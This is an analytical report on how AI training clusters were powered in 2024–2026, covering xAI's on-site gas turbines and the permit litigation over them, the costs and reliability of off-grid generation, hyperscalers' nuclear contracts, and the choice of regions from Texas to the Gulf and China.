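Forecasts made in 2025 put the largest training run of 2028 at 1 to 5 GW. Many American utilities could not connect a new campus of that size by then. xAI had already chosen not to wait for its utility. In the summer of 2024 it began running a large cluster in Memphis mainly on rented gas generators, and other developers copied the idea. By September 2026, manufacturers had firm orders for 75 GW of on-site generation for AI, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Only about 3 GW of computers were due to be running on such power by the end of the year.

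### Colossus 1

xAI built its first cluster, Colossus, on a former Electrolux site in southwest Memphis. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put the construction time at 122 days. When the cluster started up in July 2024, its grid connection could carry 8 MW, according to DatacenterDynamics, about a twentieth of the 150 MW it was built to use.

Trailer-mounted generators supplied the rest of the power. In an August 2024 letter to the county health department, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (Pearson, Adams and colleagues, 2024), local and environmental groups counted at least 18 units with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. Four were 16 MW gas turbines and the rest were much smaller. The groups identified the small units as turbines too, but they were probably piston engines. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and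 Patel, 2025) reports that xAI used 34 truck-mounted engine systems from VoltaGrid. xAI avoided the manufacturers' waiting lists for turbines by renting them from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which already owned a fleet.

By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Together they could generate up to 421 MW.

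According to DatacenterDynamics, the grid connection was increased to 150 MW in November 2024. This was probably when the increase was approved, because Fortune (2025) reported in January that the utility still had to build a substation, at xAI's expense, before it could deliver the power. The site was receiving the full 150 MW by 1 May 2025, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). About half of the operating turbines stayed to power an extension of the cluster until a second substation was ready. By October, Colossus took grid power outside peak hours and used its own generators when grid demand was high, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

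Gas generation allowed xAI to start almost ten months before the substation opened. xAI released Grok 3 during those months, in February 2025, so on-site generation probably supplied much of the power for the training run. A training run of about 150 MW therefore did not have to wait for a grid connection.

The industry calls this arrangement "bridge power". It suits training particularly well because the owner can tolerate some outages and so save money on spare generators. The site also doesn't need the usual diesel backup, since the gas turbines become the backup once the grid connection arrives. Pandey and colleagues estimate that opening 200 MW of AI computing six months early brings in an extra $1 billion to $1.2 billion in revenue.

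Running a cluster on a few turbines proved harder than xAI expected. The cluster's power draw jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and such swings twist a turbine's shaft back and forth and wear it out. A large grid spreads the swings across thousands of spinning generators. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb them and to power the site during short outages.

### Colossus 2 and the Mississippi power plant

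On 7 March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse for its second Memphis cluster, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. By 22 August it had installed enough chillers to cool about 200 MW of computers. Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe had needed 15 months to build as much, according to *xAI's Colossus 2*.

The power plant is across the state line from the cluster, at a former Duke Energy site in Southaven, Mississippi, that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. xAI built power lines from there to the cluster. The location mattered because a power plant's permit depends on where the gas burns. Tennessee residents had been fighting the turbines at Colossus 1, while Mississippi let xAI run "temporary" turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 Mississippi's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

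The plant grew from 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 to 57 by June 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), which cites the news site Mississippi Today. In July 2026 its capacity was about 1,775 MW, as much as the largest power plants in the state, according to Scientific American. xAI had assembled well over a gigawatt within about a year of buying the site. A campus that takes all its power from the grid would need about five years to get the same capacity in a region short of generation, based on the schedule worked out earlier.

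xAI did not finance all of this alone. Solaris agreed to put 900 MW of turbines into a joint venture in which it owns 50.1% and xAI 49.9%. In late 2025 xAI was still an exception, and Pandey and colleagues wrote that every other major AI cluster ran on grid power.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Utilities normally build large gas plants, in which the hot exhaust from a heavy turbine boils water to drive a second, steam turbine. This "combined cycle" turns more than 60% of the energy in the gas into electricity, but the plants are slow to build. Developers who need power sooner use smaller machines. Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. Industrial turbines work the same way but are designed for use on the ground, with lower temperatures and simpler parts. Piston engines resemble those in trucks and ships. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a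 chemical reaction, without burning it.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Delivery and installation | Efficiency | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy turbine, combined cycle | about 400 MW | after 2030 for new orders, including 2 years or more to install | over 60% | $900 in 2024, higher since |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months, then 2–4 weeks | 33–40% | $1,700–2,000 |
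| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months, then a few weeks | about 35% | $1,500–1,800 |
| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | 15–24 months, of which installing the larger engines can take 10 | about 40% | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | a few weeks to install | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 |

The prices, except the $900 for a heavy turbine plant, and most of the delivery times come from Pandey and colleagues. They date from December 2025, when both prices and delivery times were rising for every type. The $900 is Epoch AI's 2024 figure.

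Some of the efficiencies are calculated from fuel use. One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 British thermal units (Btu). The 16 MW turbines at Colossus burn 9,630 Btu of gas for each kilowatt-hour they generate, so they convert 35% of the gas's energy into electricity. The figure for piston engines comes from a planned Texas campus's contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to run about 750 MW of engines. For the same electricity, a turbine that is 35% efficient burns about 70% more gas than a combined-cycle plant and emits about 70% more carbon dioxide.

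Availability has mattered more to buyers than any of these specifications. A 200 MW plant for Meta in Ohio combines three kinds of industrial turbine with 15 piston engines, a mixture that is harder to maintain. Pandey and colleagues take this as a sign that the builder bought whatever it could get in time.

The turbine shortage has also pushed buyers toward piston engines. Developers compete with utilities for turbines, but utilities seldom want piston engines. Most piston engine parts are ordinary iron, steel and aluminum, while turbine blades need rare alloys. Only four Western companies make the blades. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers in September 2026, up from 12 a year earlier.

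A resold delivery slot for a turbine costs extra. In one case, the buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% more once all costs were included. This premium is small compared with the price of the chips that would otherwise sit idle.

Using many small generators adds maintenance work. A 2 GW plant built from 5 MW engines needs about 500 of them, including spares. If each needs minor service every 2,000 hours, staff must service about 40 a week. Fuel cells need less day-to-day attention, but their stacks, where the reaction takes place, wear out after five or six years.

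### Spare units for a 1 GW campus

The American grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, with roughly six hours of outages a year, because thousands of power plants back each other up. A campus without a grid connection has to supply its own backup, and the number of spare generators it needs depends on the size of each generator.

Suppose a campus draws 1 GW in total and each of its generators is out of service 5% of the time for repairs or maintenance, independently of the others. The table shows how many generators the campus would need to match the grid's reliability.

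| Generator | Units that carry 1 GW | Units to install | Installed capacity | Excess over 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 MW piston engine | 236 | 262 | 1.11 GW | 11% |
| 30 MW aircraft-derived turbine | 34 | 42 | 1.26 GW | 26% |
| 400 MW heavy turbine | 3 | 6 | 2.4 GW | 140% |

A plant with 262 engines has about 13 out of service on average, and more than 26 out at once for only about three hours a year. Outages average out less in a plant with only a few heavy turbines. With five, fewer than three would be working for about ten hours a year, slightly more than the grid's six hours, so the plant needs a sixth turbine. The extra turbine cancels much of the advantage of heavy turbines' lower price and fuel use, unless the developer uses smaller machines, batteries or a grid connection as backup instead.

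If the 1 GW counts only IT power, the plant must also cover cooling on the hottest day. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of computers and 2.3 GW of engines, which is 64% more. Pandey and colleagues attribute an increase of 40 to 50% to cooling and other site loads, and a further 10 to 17% to spare engines. The range for spare engines is consistent with the 11% in the table. At the same ratio of engines to computers, a campus with 1 GW of computers would need about 1.6 GW of engines.

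Hot weather also reduces turbine output, so a site in the Southwest needs a few more turbines. Spare units don't help if something stops every generator at once, such as an interruption in the gas supply. To guard against that, a developer needs a second pipeline, stored gas or a grid connection.

### Cost against grid power

On-site power is often much more expensive than grid power, mainly because of the spare capacity, according to Pandey and colleagues. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computers.

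How much that adds to the price of electricity depends on how long the plant runs. Suppose the computers run constantly, the site draws 1.3 GW on average, the developer pays 10% a year on its investment, and gas costs $4 per million Btu. Over 15 years, the plant would cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the gas a little over 3 cents, for a total of about 9 cents before maintenance. Epoch AI's figure for grid power is 8.7 cents. If a grid connection replaced the plant after five years and the developer had to recover the whole investment by then, the total would be about 15 cents. That overstates the cost of bridge power, since the generators can serve as backup or move to another site.

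Even at 15 cents, power would add only about 7% to the yearly cost of a data center, because grid electricity accounts for about a tenth of that cost. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of computers selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to cover the price of the power plant in about 20 days. For companies that rent out computing capacity, Pandey and colleagues used $10 billion to $12 billion a year. At that rate, covering the price of the plant would take about half a year, still much less than the wait for a grid connection.

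Developers can therefore use on-site gas to avoid a delay at a moderate extra cost, provided they have the money at the start. Smaller developers find that money harder to raise, because lenders want a long-term customer, customers want a credible schedule, and a credible schedule requires large deposits on equipment. Companies such as VoltaGrid have begun to act as private utilities that own the generators and sell the electricity under long contracts.

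### How expectations changed

In October 2025, Epoch AI described off-grid generation as a stopgap and noted that a gigawatt would need major infrastructure, such as a large gas pipeline. It knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, but OpenAI and Oracle ordered the 2.3 GW plant for Shackelford County that same month. By September 2026, that campus was about to start operating.

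In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which had followed xAI's turbines closely, forecast that on-site generation would power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. They reported that leading developers were planning off-grid sites of 5 GW or more in Texas, where permits for gas plants are easier to get. They also found that developers had got around the shortage of large turbines far more easily than many had feared.

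The forecast depends on the company's estimate of how much firm capacity the grid can spare for new customers after meeting peak demand and keeping a reserve. By that estimate, spare capacity was already close to zero and would turn negative by 2027. In 2030 alone, data centers would add 84 GW, roughly four times the firm capacity the grid would gain that year. The forecast assumes on-site power fills the gap, so the amount of on-site power depends heavily on predicted demand. If developers build fewer data centers, on-site generation shrinks first.

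SemiAnalysis sells the *Energy Model* behind these figures to customers including investors, data center developers and utilities, and a boom in on-site power gives them a reason to buy it. The company's order count is better evidence than its forecast because it includes only binding orders for specific AI projects. Customers placed about 20 GW of these orders in the second quarter of 2026. The use of on-site power had also spread well beyond xAI. Microsoft had signed contracts for over 5 GW of on-site capacity in 2026, and Anthropic's main Texas campus was planned to have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid power.

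Turbine orders can still fail to become power plants. Holbrook and colleagues describe buyers who paid deposits without having a data center to put the turbines in. The 3 GW of computers due to use on-site power by the end of 2026 equals about a seventh of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected American data centers to add that year. In late 2026 on-site gas was therefore an established way to power a large campus, but most data centers still relied on the grid.

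The insurance broker Howden is more cautious. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports Howden's estimate that data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from off-grid sources by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at its 2025 level of about 5%. Howden considers this unlikely. Because the estimate is not a forecast of what developers will build, Howden's doubts are about the scale of the shift more than its direction.

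### Pipelines

Natural gas is plentiful in the United States, but a campus needs guaranteed daily delivery to its site. Developers in Texas can often build a pipeline themselves, with approval from a single state agency. Elsewhere, building the pipeline can take longer than installing the generators. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline for power plants that will supply a Meta campus through the grid is due to deliver its first gas 19 months after the federal application.

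A late gas pipeline has held up Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The pipeline was due in service on 15 August 2026 but still had no approved route on that date. The pipeline company now plans to start service on 1 February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May, and full output of 2.45 GW only in mid-2028.

Gas contracts also help to distinguish real projects from announcements. The developer of the Texas campus has contracted for enough gas to run 750 MW of engines but has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW, about seven times as much. It may sign more gas contracts later, or it may have applied for far more than it intends to build.

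### Air permits

Gas generators emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form smog. American regulators judge a plant by its "potential to emit", the amount it would release running at full output all year. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant usually needs a full federal review, which can add years. The threshold is lower where the air is already bad, and in Dallas and Houston it is 25 tons.

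A gigawatt campus exceeds these limits. With good controls, a generator might emit 0.1 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 1 GW running all year would emit about 970 tons, almost four times the federal limit. A developer can accept a legal cap on operating hours or fuel to stay under the limits, but a cap suits a training cluster poorly because the cluster runs day and night.

The developer of Project Jupiter tried this approach in November 2025, when it applied for permits for two separate power plants on the campus, each with emissions capped just below 250 tons. The state regulator found that caps so close to the limit could not be enforced in practice. The developer lowered them to 245 tons, but some 7,155 public comments led to a hearing, and in April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications. It switched to fuel cells, which would cut NOx emissions by about 92%, to 37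 tons a year. Opponents continued to fight the project. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the new permit proceeding, and on 1 September it refused to lift the halt.

Fuel cells have been easier to permit in Texas, where a proposed 560 MW plant received a standard permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. Permitting difficulty therefore varies far more by state than by type of generator, and developers choose sites accordingly.

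### The dispute over xAI's turbines

xAI ran its first turbines in Memphis without air permits. Officials said an exemption allowed this for up to 364 days, according to Fortune (2025). Federal law does exempt portable engines that stay at a site for less than a year, but Pearson and colleagues argued in their 2024 letter that the exemption did not cover xAI's turbines. It excludes any engine that is subject to a federal emission standard, and one such standard applies to turbines that burn more than 10 million Btu an hour, even on a trailer. Each of the 16 MW turbines burned about 155 million. A federal rule of January 2026 confirmed that turbines of this size fall under the standard, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

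The groups also objected because Memphis already had too much smog. They calculated that the first 18 units could emit about 130 tons of NOx a year, which would make them the ninth-largest source in the county.

In July 2025 the county granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines in Memphis, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* reports that the turbines can generate 247 MW and must have emission controls. By then xAI was moving its main power supply to Mississippi, where the dispute continued.

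The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 over the turbines in Southaven. It asked the court to stop xAI from running them until it had air permits. The plant allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year, 20 times the federal threshold, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. (xAI is now part of SpaceX.)

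In June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. The Defense Department called the data center critical to national security and disclosed that the military had used xAI's Grok models in the Iran war, according to DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026). Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled in October that it could not end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case.

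On 30 October 2026 Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which quotes CNBC, she found that the NAACP had the right to sue under the Clean Air Act and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution rules. The second finding weakens the argument that turbines on trailers need no permit, but Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

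If the NAACP wins, the court could order xAI to shut down turbines that have no permit. The March 2026 permit covers 1.2 GW of the 1.775 GW the plant had by July, so xAI might keep about two-thirds of its capacity if the turbines now running meet the permit's terms. Other developers could no longer start up with trailer-mounted turbines while they wait for a permit. They could still use portable piston engines, which the federal exemption covers for up to a year.

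## 2024 to 2026: nuclear contracts and the move to power-rich regions

Rented gas turbines gave xAI power within months. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta also turned to nuclear plants, which emit no carbon dioxide and run day and night, as training clusters do. Their main contracts cover more than 12 GW. Most of that power comes from reactors that already supply other customers, and less than 2 GW of new nuclear power is likely to come online before 2030. For campuses that open before then, the choice of region has mattered more than nuclear contracts.

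### Amazon and the Susquehanna plant

In March 2024 Amazon's cloud division bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania from Talen Energy, the plant's majority owner. Amazon paid $650 million and planned a 960 MW data center, with commitments to buy power that would rise in steps of 120 MW from 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*. The campus would take its electricity from the 2.5 GW plant without using public transmission lines.

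The plant's grid agreement allowed it to supply 300 MW this way. The grid operator, PJM, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to raise the limit to 480 MW. Two large utilities, American Electric Power and Exelon, objected. They argued that the campus would still rely on the grid, for example when a reactor shut down, but would not pay its share of the cost. They estimated that other customers might have to pay up to $140 million more a year.

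FERC rejected the change in November 2024 by two votes to one, because PJM had not shown that the plant needed special terms. Talen and Amazon then restructured the deal so that it didn't need FERC's approval. Under a 17-year, $18 billion contract from June 2025, the plant sells Amazon up to 1,920 MW through the grid, according to POWER Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. Amazon draws the power as other grid customers do and pays for transmission. World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership* reports that the direct supply was to end in spring 2026, once the transmission line work was complete. Talen can also deliver the power to Amazon's other sites in Pennsylvania.

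Amazon got twice as much power as it had first planned, though deliveries will increase over a long period. The contract provides 840 to 1,200 MW in 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW in 2032, according to Utility Dive. At the contract's peak, Amazon will buy about three quarters of the plant's output. The plant had been supplying all of this electricity to the region, so other plants will have to replace it, and PJM is already short of firm capacity.

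### Microsoft and Three Mile Island

In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania, for 20 years. A different reactor at the site partly melted down in 1979. This one ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. Constellation Energy has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and aims to generate electricity there before the end of 2027, according to *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026).

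Restarting a nuclear plant can still require new transmission lines, even though it needs no new site or reactor. PJM told Constellation that the Crane plant would probably not be able to connect to the grid until 2031, as Kearney reported for Reuters in March 2026. Constellation's chief executive said days later that 2027 was still the target, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026).

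The two dates partly refer to different things. PJM had approved a connection from 2027, but the upgrades needed to carry the plant's full output might take until after 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). To avoid the wait, Constellation asked to move grid rights to Crane from two old units at its Eddystone plant, near Philadelphia, and keep those units running without the rights, which covered 760 MW of firm capacity. The units had been due to close in 2025, but the federal government ordered them to stay open.

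FERC agreed on 1 June 2026, finding that the transfer could make Crane fully operational before the end of 2030. That timing still allows for a delay of three years, though the plant may deliver part of its output in the meantime.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its environmental review in September and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation also needs one exemption and three license amendments from the commission.

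No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began to decommission it, according to the Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). The owners of three American plants are trying to restart them, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. Palisades in Michigan is the closest to restarting, and it has no contract with a large technology company. Its owner began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused when a fuel assembly tilted.

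Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that a restart involves a lot of work but is relatively straightforward. But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the owners are not spending enough on safety, since the plants were designed when the weather was milder. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) cites the three projects as evidence that regulators can move quickly. Faster licensing would not help Crane much, because the latest date in its schedule depends on transmission.

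### Google and Meta

Google has focused mostly on existing plants. In October 2026 it agreed to finance upgrades at 11 of Constellation's reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. These upgrades, which the industry calls "uprates", use better turbines, steam generators and controls to get more electricity from an operating reactor. They will add 890 MW in total, and the first is due by 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. That is over five times Epoch AI's 2024 price for an ordinary gas plant, but uprates need neither a fuel pipeline nor a new place in the interconnection queue.

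Google also agreed to buy 2,700 MW from plants that Constellation already runs in PJM's area. It has a contract for about 96 MW from an uprate in Georgia, and it is the main customer for the restart of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026) gives that plant's capacity as over 600 MW. When NextEra announced the contract in October 2025, it planned to restart the reactor in early 2029.

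Amazon has a similar contract for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The deal will add 190 MW and extend the plant's life, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026).

Meta signed its first large nuclear contract in June 2025, for the output of Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois. In January 2026 it added three more suppliers. Vistra will sell Meta power from two operating plants in Ohio and from capacity increases at those plants and a third in Pennsylvania. Oklo and TerraPower, two young companies, plan to build new reactors. The January contracts total 6.6 GW by 2035, including all options.

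| Buyer | Plant or supplier | MW | New or already on the grid | First delivery as planned in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Susquehanna | 1,920 | On the grid | Under way; at least 840 MW in 2029 |
| Microsoft | Crane (Three Mile Island) | 835 | New (restart) | 2027; full output possibly in 2030 or later |
| Google | Duane Arnold | over 600 | New (restart) | Early 2029 |
| Google | 11 Constellation reactors | 890 | New (uprates) | First by 2028, last by the end of 2032 |
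| Google | Constellation's other PJM output | 2,700 | On the grid | Plants already running |
| Google | Kairos Power, Tennessee | 50 | New reactor | 2030 |
| Meta | Clinton | 1,121 | On the grid, except 30 MW | June 2027 |
| Meta | Vistra, two Ohio plants | 2,176 | On the grid | Late 2026 |
| Meta | Vistra, uprates at three plants | 433 | New (uprates) | Complete by 2034 |
| Meta | Oklo, Ohio | 1,200 | New reactors | 2030 at the earliest |
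| Meta | TerraPower, first two units | 690 | New reactors | 2032 at the earliest |

### What can arrive before 2028 and before 2030

About 8 GW of the power in the table was already on the grid when the companies signed, and less than 5 GW is new. Contracts for existing power can still add to supply if the plant would otherwise have closed. Three Mile Island shut down in 2019 because it couldn't sell its power at a high enough price, and Clinton was about to lose a state subsidy. But electricity prices in 2026 were high enough that most of the reactors would have kept running without the contracts.

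Crane is the only sizable new source before 2028, and it will supply at most 835 MW, possibly less at first. Duane Arnold adds about 600 MW before 2030. If Constellation completes its uprates at an even pace from 2028 to 2032, two fifths of them, about 350 MW, will be ready by 2030. The total would then be about 1.8 GW, less than a tenth of what SemiAnalysis expected American data centers to add in 2026 alone. Any delay to a restart would reduce that total.

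Corio's forecast is consistent with this. She expects Google's agreements to provide nearly a quarter of a federal goal of 5 GW from uprates and restarts by the end of the decade. Adding Crane brings the total to about 2 GW.

Even this power will not go directly to a training cluster. The restarted and upgraded reactors sell into regional grids, and a contract with one of them does not give a campus a substation or a place in the connection queue. Duane Arnold helps a cluster in Iowa only if the local utility can connect the cluster. Amazon's campus beside Susquehanna is the only site in the table that a large data center shares with its reactor. The plant supplied the campus directly with up to 300 MW before the redesign. The campus could take as much as 1.2 GW in 2029 if Amazon used the whole contract there, which is about the power demand of the largest training run that EPRI's white paper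 forecast for 2028.

The new reactors are due too late to affect any training run of the 2020s. None of their three developers has a commercial power reactor in operation, so the dates in the table should be read more as goals than as firm schedules.

### Abilene, New Carlisle and Hyperion

Developers who need power before 2030 look for a region that has it or can add it quickly. Spare generation matters most, followed by large gas pipelines, but both are of little use if the utility is reluctant or permits are slow. For example, Talen wanted to develop a data center on farmland near its 1.5 GW gas plant in Montour County, Pennsylvania, but all three county commissioners voted against rezoning the land in February 2026, according to Good. Talen still plans to sign a 1 GW data center contract for delivery in 2028.

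Abilene, in western Texas, became the first site of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investor SoftBank. The landowner, Lancium, already had approval for a 1.2 GW grid connection when the developer Crusoe started building there in 2024. Lancium had chosen the area for its wind farms, which often produce more electricity than the lines to Texas's big cities can carry. A large customer near the wind farms can use the surplus, which would otherwise be wasted.

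Because wind power is intermittent, the campus also depends on the rest of the Texas grid and on about 360 MW of its own gas turbines. It also helped that the Texas grid operator connects projects without waiting for upgrades to the wider network. Stargate has since expanded well beyond Abilene. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects more than 9 GW across the program's American sites by 2029.

Amazon built its largest campus for Anthropic on former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana. It plans to draw about 2.2 GW there, all through the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power. The area already had plentiful generation and strong transmission lines. Indiana Michigan Power owns a nuclear plant of about the same size across the Michigan border, and its parent, American Electric Power, runs the country's largest network of 765-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage used in the United States.

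However, the existing plants already had customers. Indiana Michigan Power expected its peak demand to rise from 2.8 GW to more than 7 GW by 2030, mostly because of data centers. One of its first steps was to agree to buy an operating 870 MW gas plant in Ohio. Buying a plant is much faster than building one, but like Amazon's contract at Susquehanna, it moves power from one set of customers to another.

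Meta chose the slower option of having the local utility build new plants for Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, in rural northeastern Louisiana. Meta plans 2 GW there by 2030 and as much as 5 GW later. The utility, Entergy, did not have enough spare capacity, so in late 2024 it asked the state regulator to approve three gas plants with a combined 2.26 GW. The regulator approved them by four votes to one in August 2025. Entergy planned to finish two in late 2028 and the third in 2029.

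Louisiana suited Entergy's plan because it has one of the densest pipeline networks in the country and is next to large gas fields. Entergy also owns both the power plants and the lines, so a single regulator could approve the whole plan in less than a year. The first two plants will still take about four years from application to operation, which matches the time SemiAnalysis gives for a new gas plant. Until they are running, Hyperion has to rely on spare capacity on the existing grid.

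The three plants will cost about $3.2 billion, or $1,400 per kilowatt, about 50% more than Epoch AI's 2024 figure. Meta's contract to pay for them lasts 15 years, while gas plants usually run for 30 or more. Consumer groups objected that Entergy's other customers would have to cover the remaining cost if Meta left. The risk to Meta is small, and the power plants cost little compared with the chips.

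Taxes may also matter more than the price of electricity. A 2024 Louisiana law exempts equipment for large data centers from sales tax. At a 5% tax rate, the exemption saves $1,500 on a $30,000 chip, which is more than a year's electricity costs for the chip and its share of the site.

Some developers also pay to gain local support. Oracle is developing a campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin. According to World Nuclear News, it offered in October 2026 to buy part of the output of the state's Point Beach nuclear plant, absorbing about $300 million of rising energy costs. The purchase needs the state regulator's approval. It would add no new power supply, but it would make the campus easier to defend to the million or more utility customers who would otherwise face the increase.

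### The Gulf and the Iran war

Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that developers would go to the Middle East if American permits were too slow, and within a year some had. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a 5 GW campus for American cloud companies. OpenAI and its partners would use 1 GW of it under the name Stargate UAE, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The United Arab Emirates has cheap gas, sunshine, a government that can approve projects quickly, and sovereign wealth funds that invest heavily in AI.

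The full 5 GW campus, running constantly, would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year. That is slightly more than the United Arab Emirates' only nuclear plant produces and about a quarter of the country's electricity. The Emirates would have to build more power plants to supply it, though they can do so without years of hearings.

In the Gulf, US controls on chip exports were a tighter limit than electricity. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, far too few for a multi-gigawatt campus. More licenses could follow, but each depends on relations with Washington as well as on Nvidia's output.

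The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, added a danger that few forecasts of AI's power supply had considered. Amazon said that in early March drones damaged its data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. A cluster worth tens of billions of dollars is an obvious target and very hard to move. The war also threatened shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Ships bound for Abu Dhabi's main port pass through the strait, including those that carry transformers and turbines.

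In April, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the strait would probably not derail the growth of AI computing. But it could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. That disruption could also affect American campuses, because an Abu Dhabi fund is one of Stargate's backers.

### The Nordic countries

Northern Scandinavia is well suited to training runs. It has cheap hydropower and too few transmission lines to send all of it south. Reservoirs can release water at any hour, so the supply is firm, and the cold air lowers the cost of cooling.

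In July 2025 the data center company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced a 230 MW site near Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle, with OpenAI as its intended first customer. They hoped to add another 290 MW later. In Finland, Google has agreed to buy up to half the output of the Loviisa nuclear plant, or about 500 MW, according to World Nuclear News. The contract supports increases in the plant's output and would keep it open until 2050.

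These sites are much smaller than the American ones. The first phase at Narvik is only about 1.5 times the size of the site where xAI trained Grok 3. Norway's hydropower plants generate about 140 terawatt-hours in a normal year. A 5 GW campus would use almost a third of that and would raise electricity prices for other users long before the country ran out of water. The Nordic countries can therefore host clusters of a few hundred megawatts quickly and cheaply, but a developer seeking several gigawatts there would need to link many sites.

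### China's electricity and Huawei's chips

If electricity limits AI, China should have a large advantage. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In 2024 it added about 430 GW of generating capacity, eight times what American developers added in 2025. More than 80% of that was wind and solar, so the gain in firm capacity was much smaller. But China also builds coal plants and long transmission lines far faster than the United States.

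The argument usually concerns the 2030s. In a typical version, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing after 2030, because American developers will by then face power bottlenecks that Chinese developers will not. The prediction also depends on China learning to make the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only one Dutch company now makes, since otherwise China would have few chips to run on the extra electricity.

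*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that chips are what hold China back. It estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Under the two sides' 2025 plans, the gap would grow to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's next chip was going to be less powerful than its best existing one, perhaps a sign of trouble at its manufacturer.

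Huawei also cannot make many chips. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computation per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost three times to nine times. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 suggests that Huawei's total computing output will be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11%.

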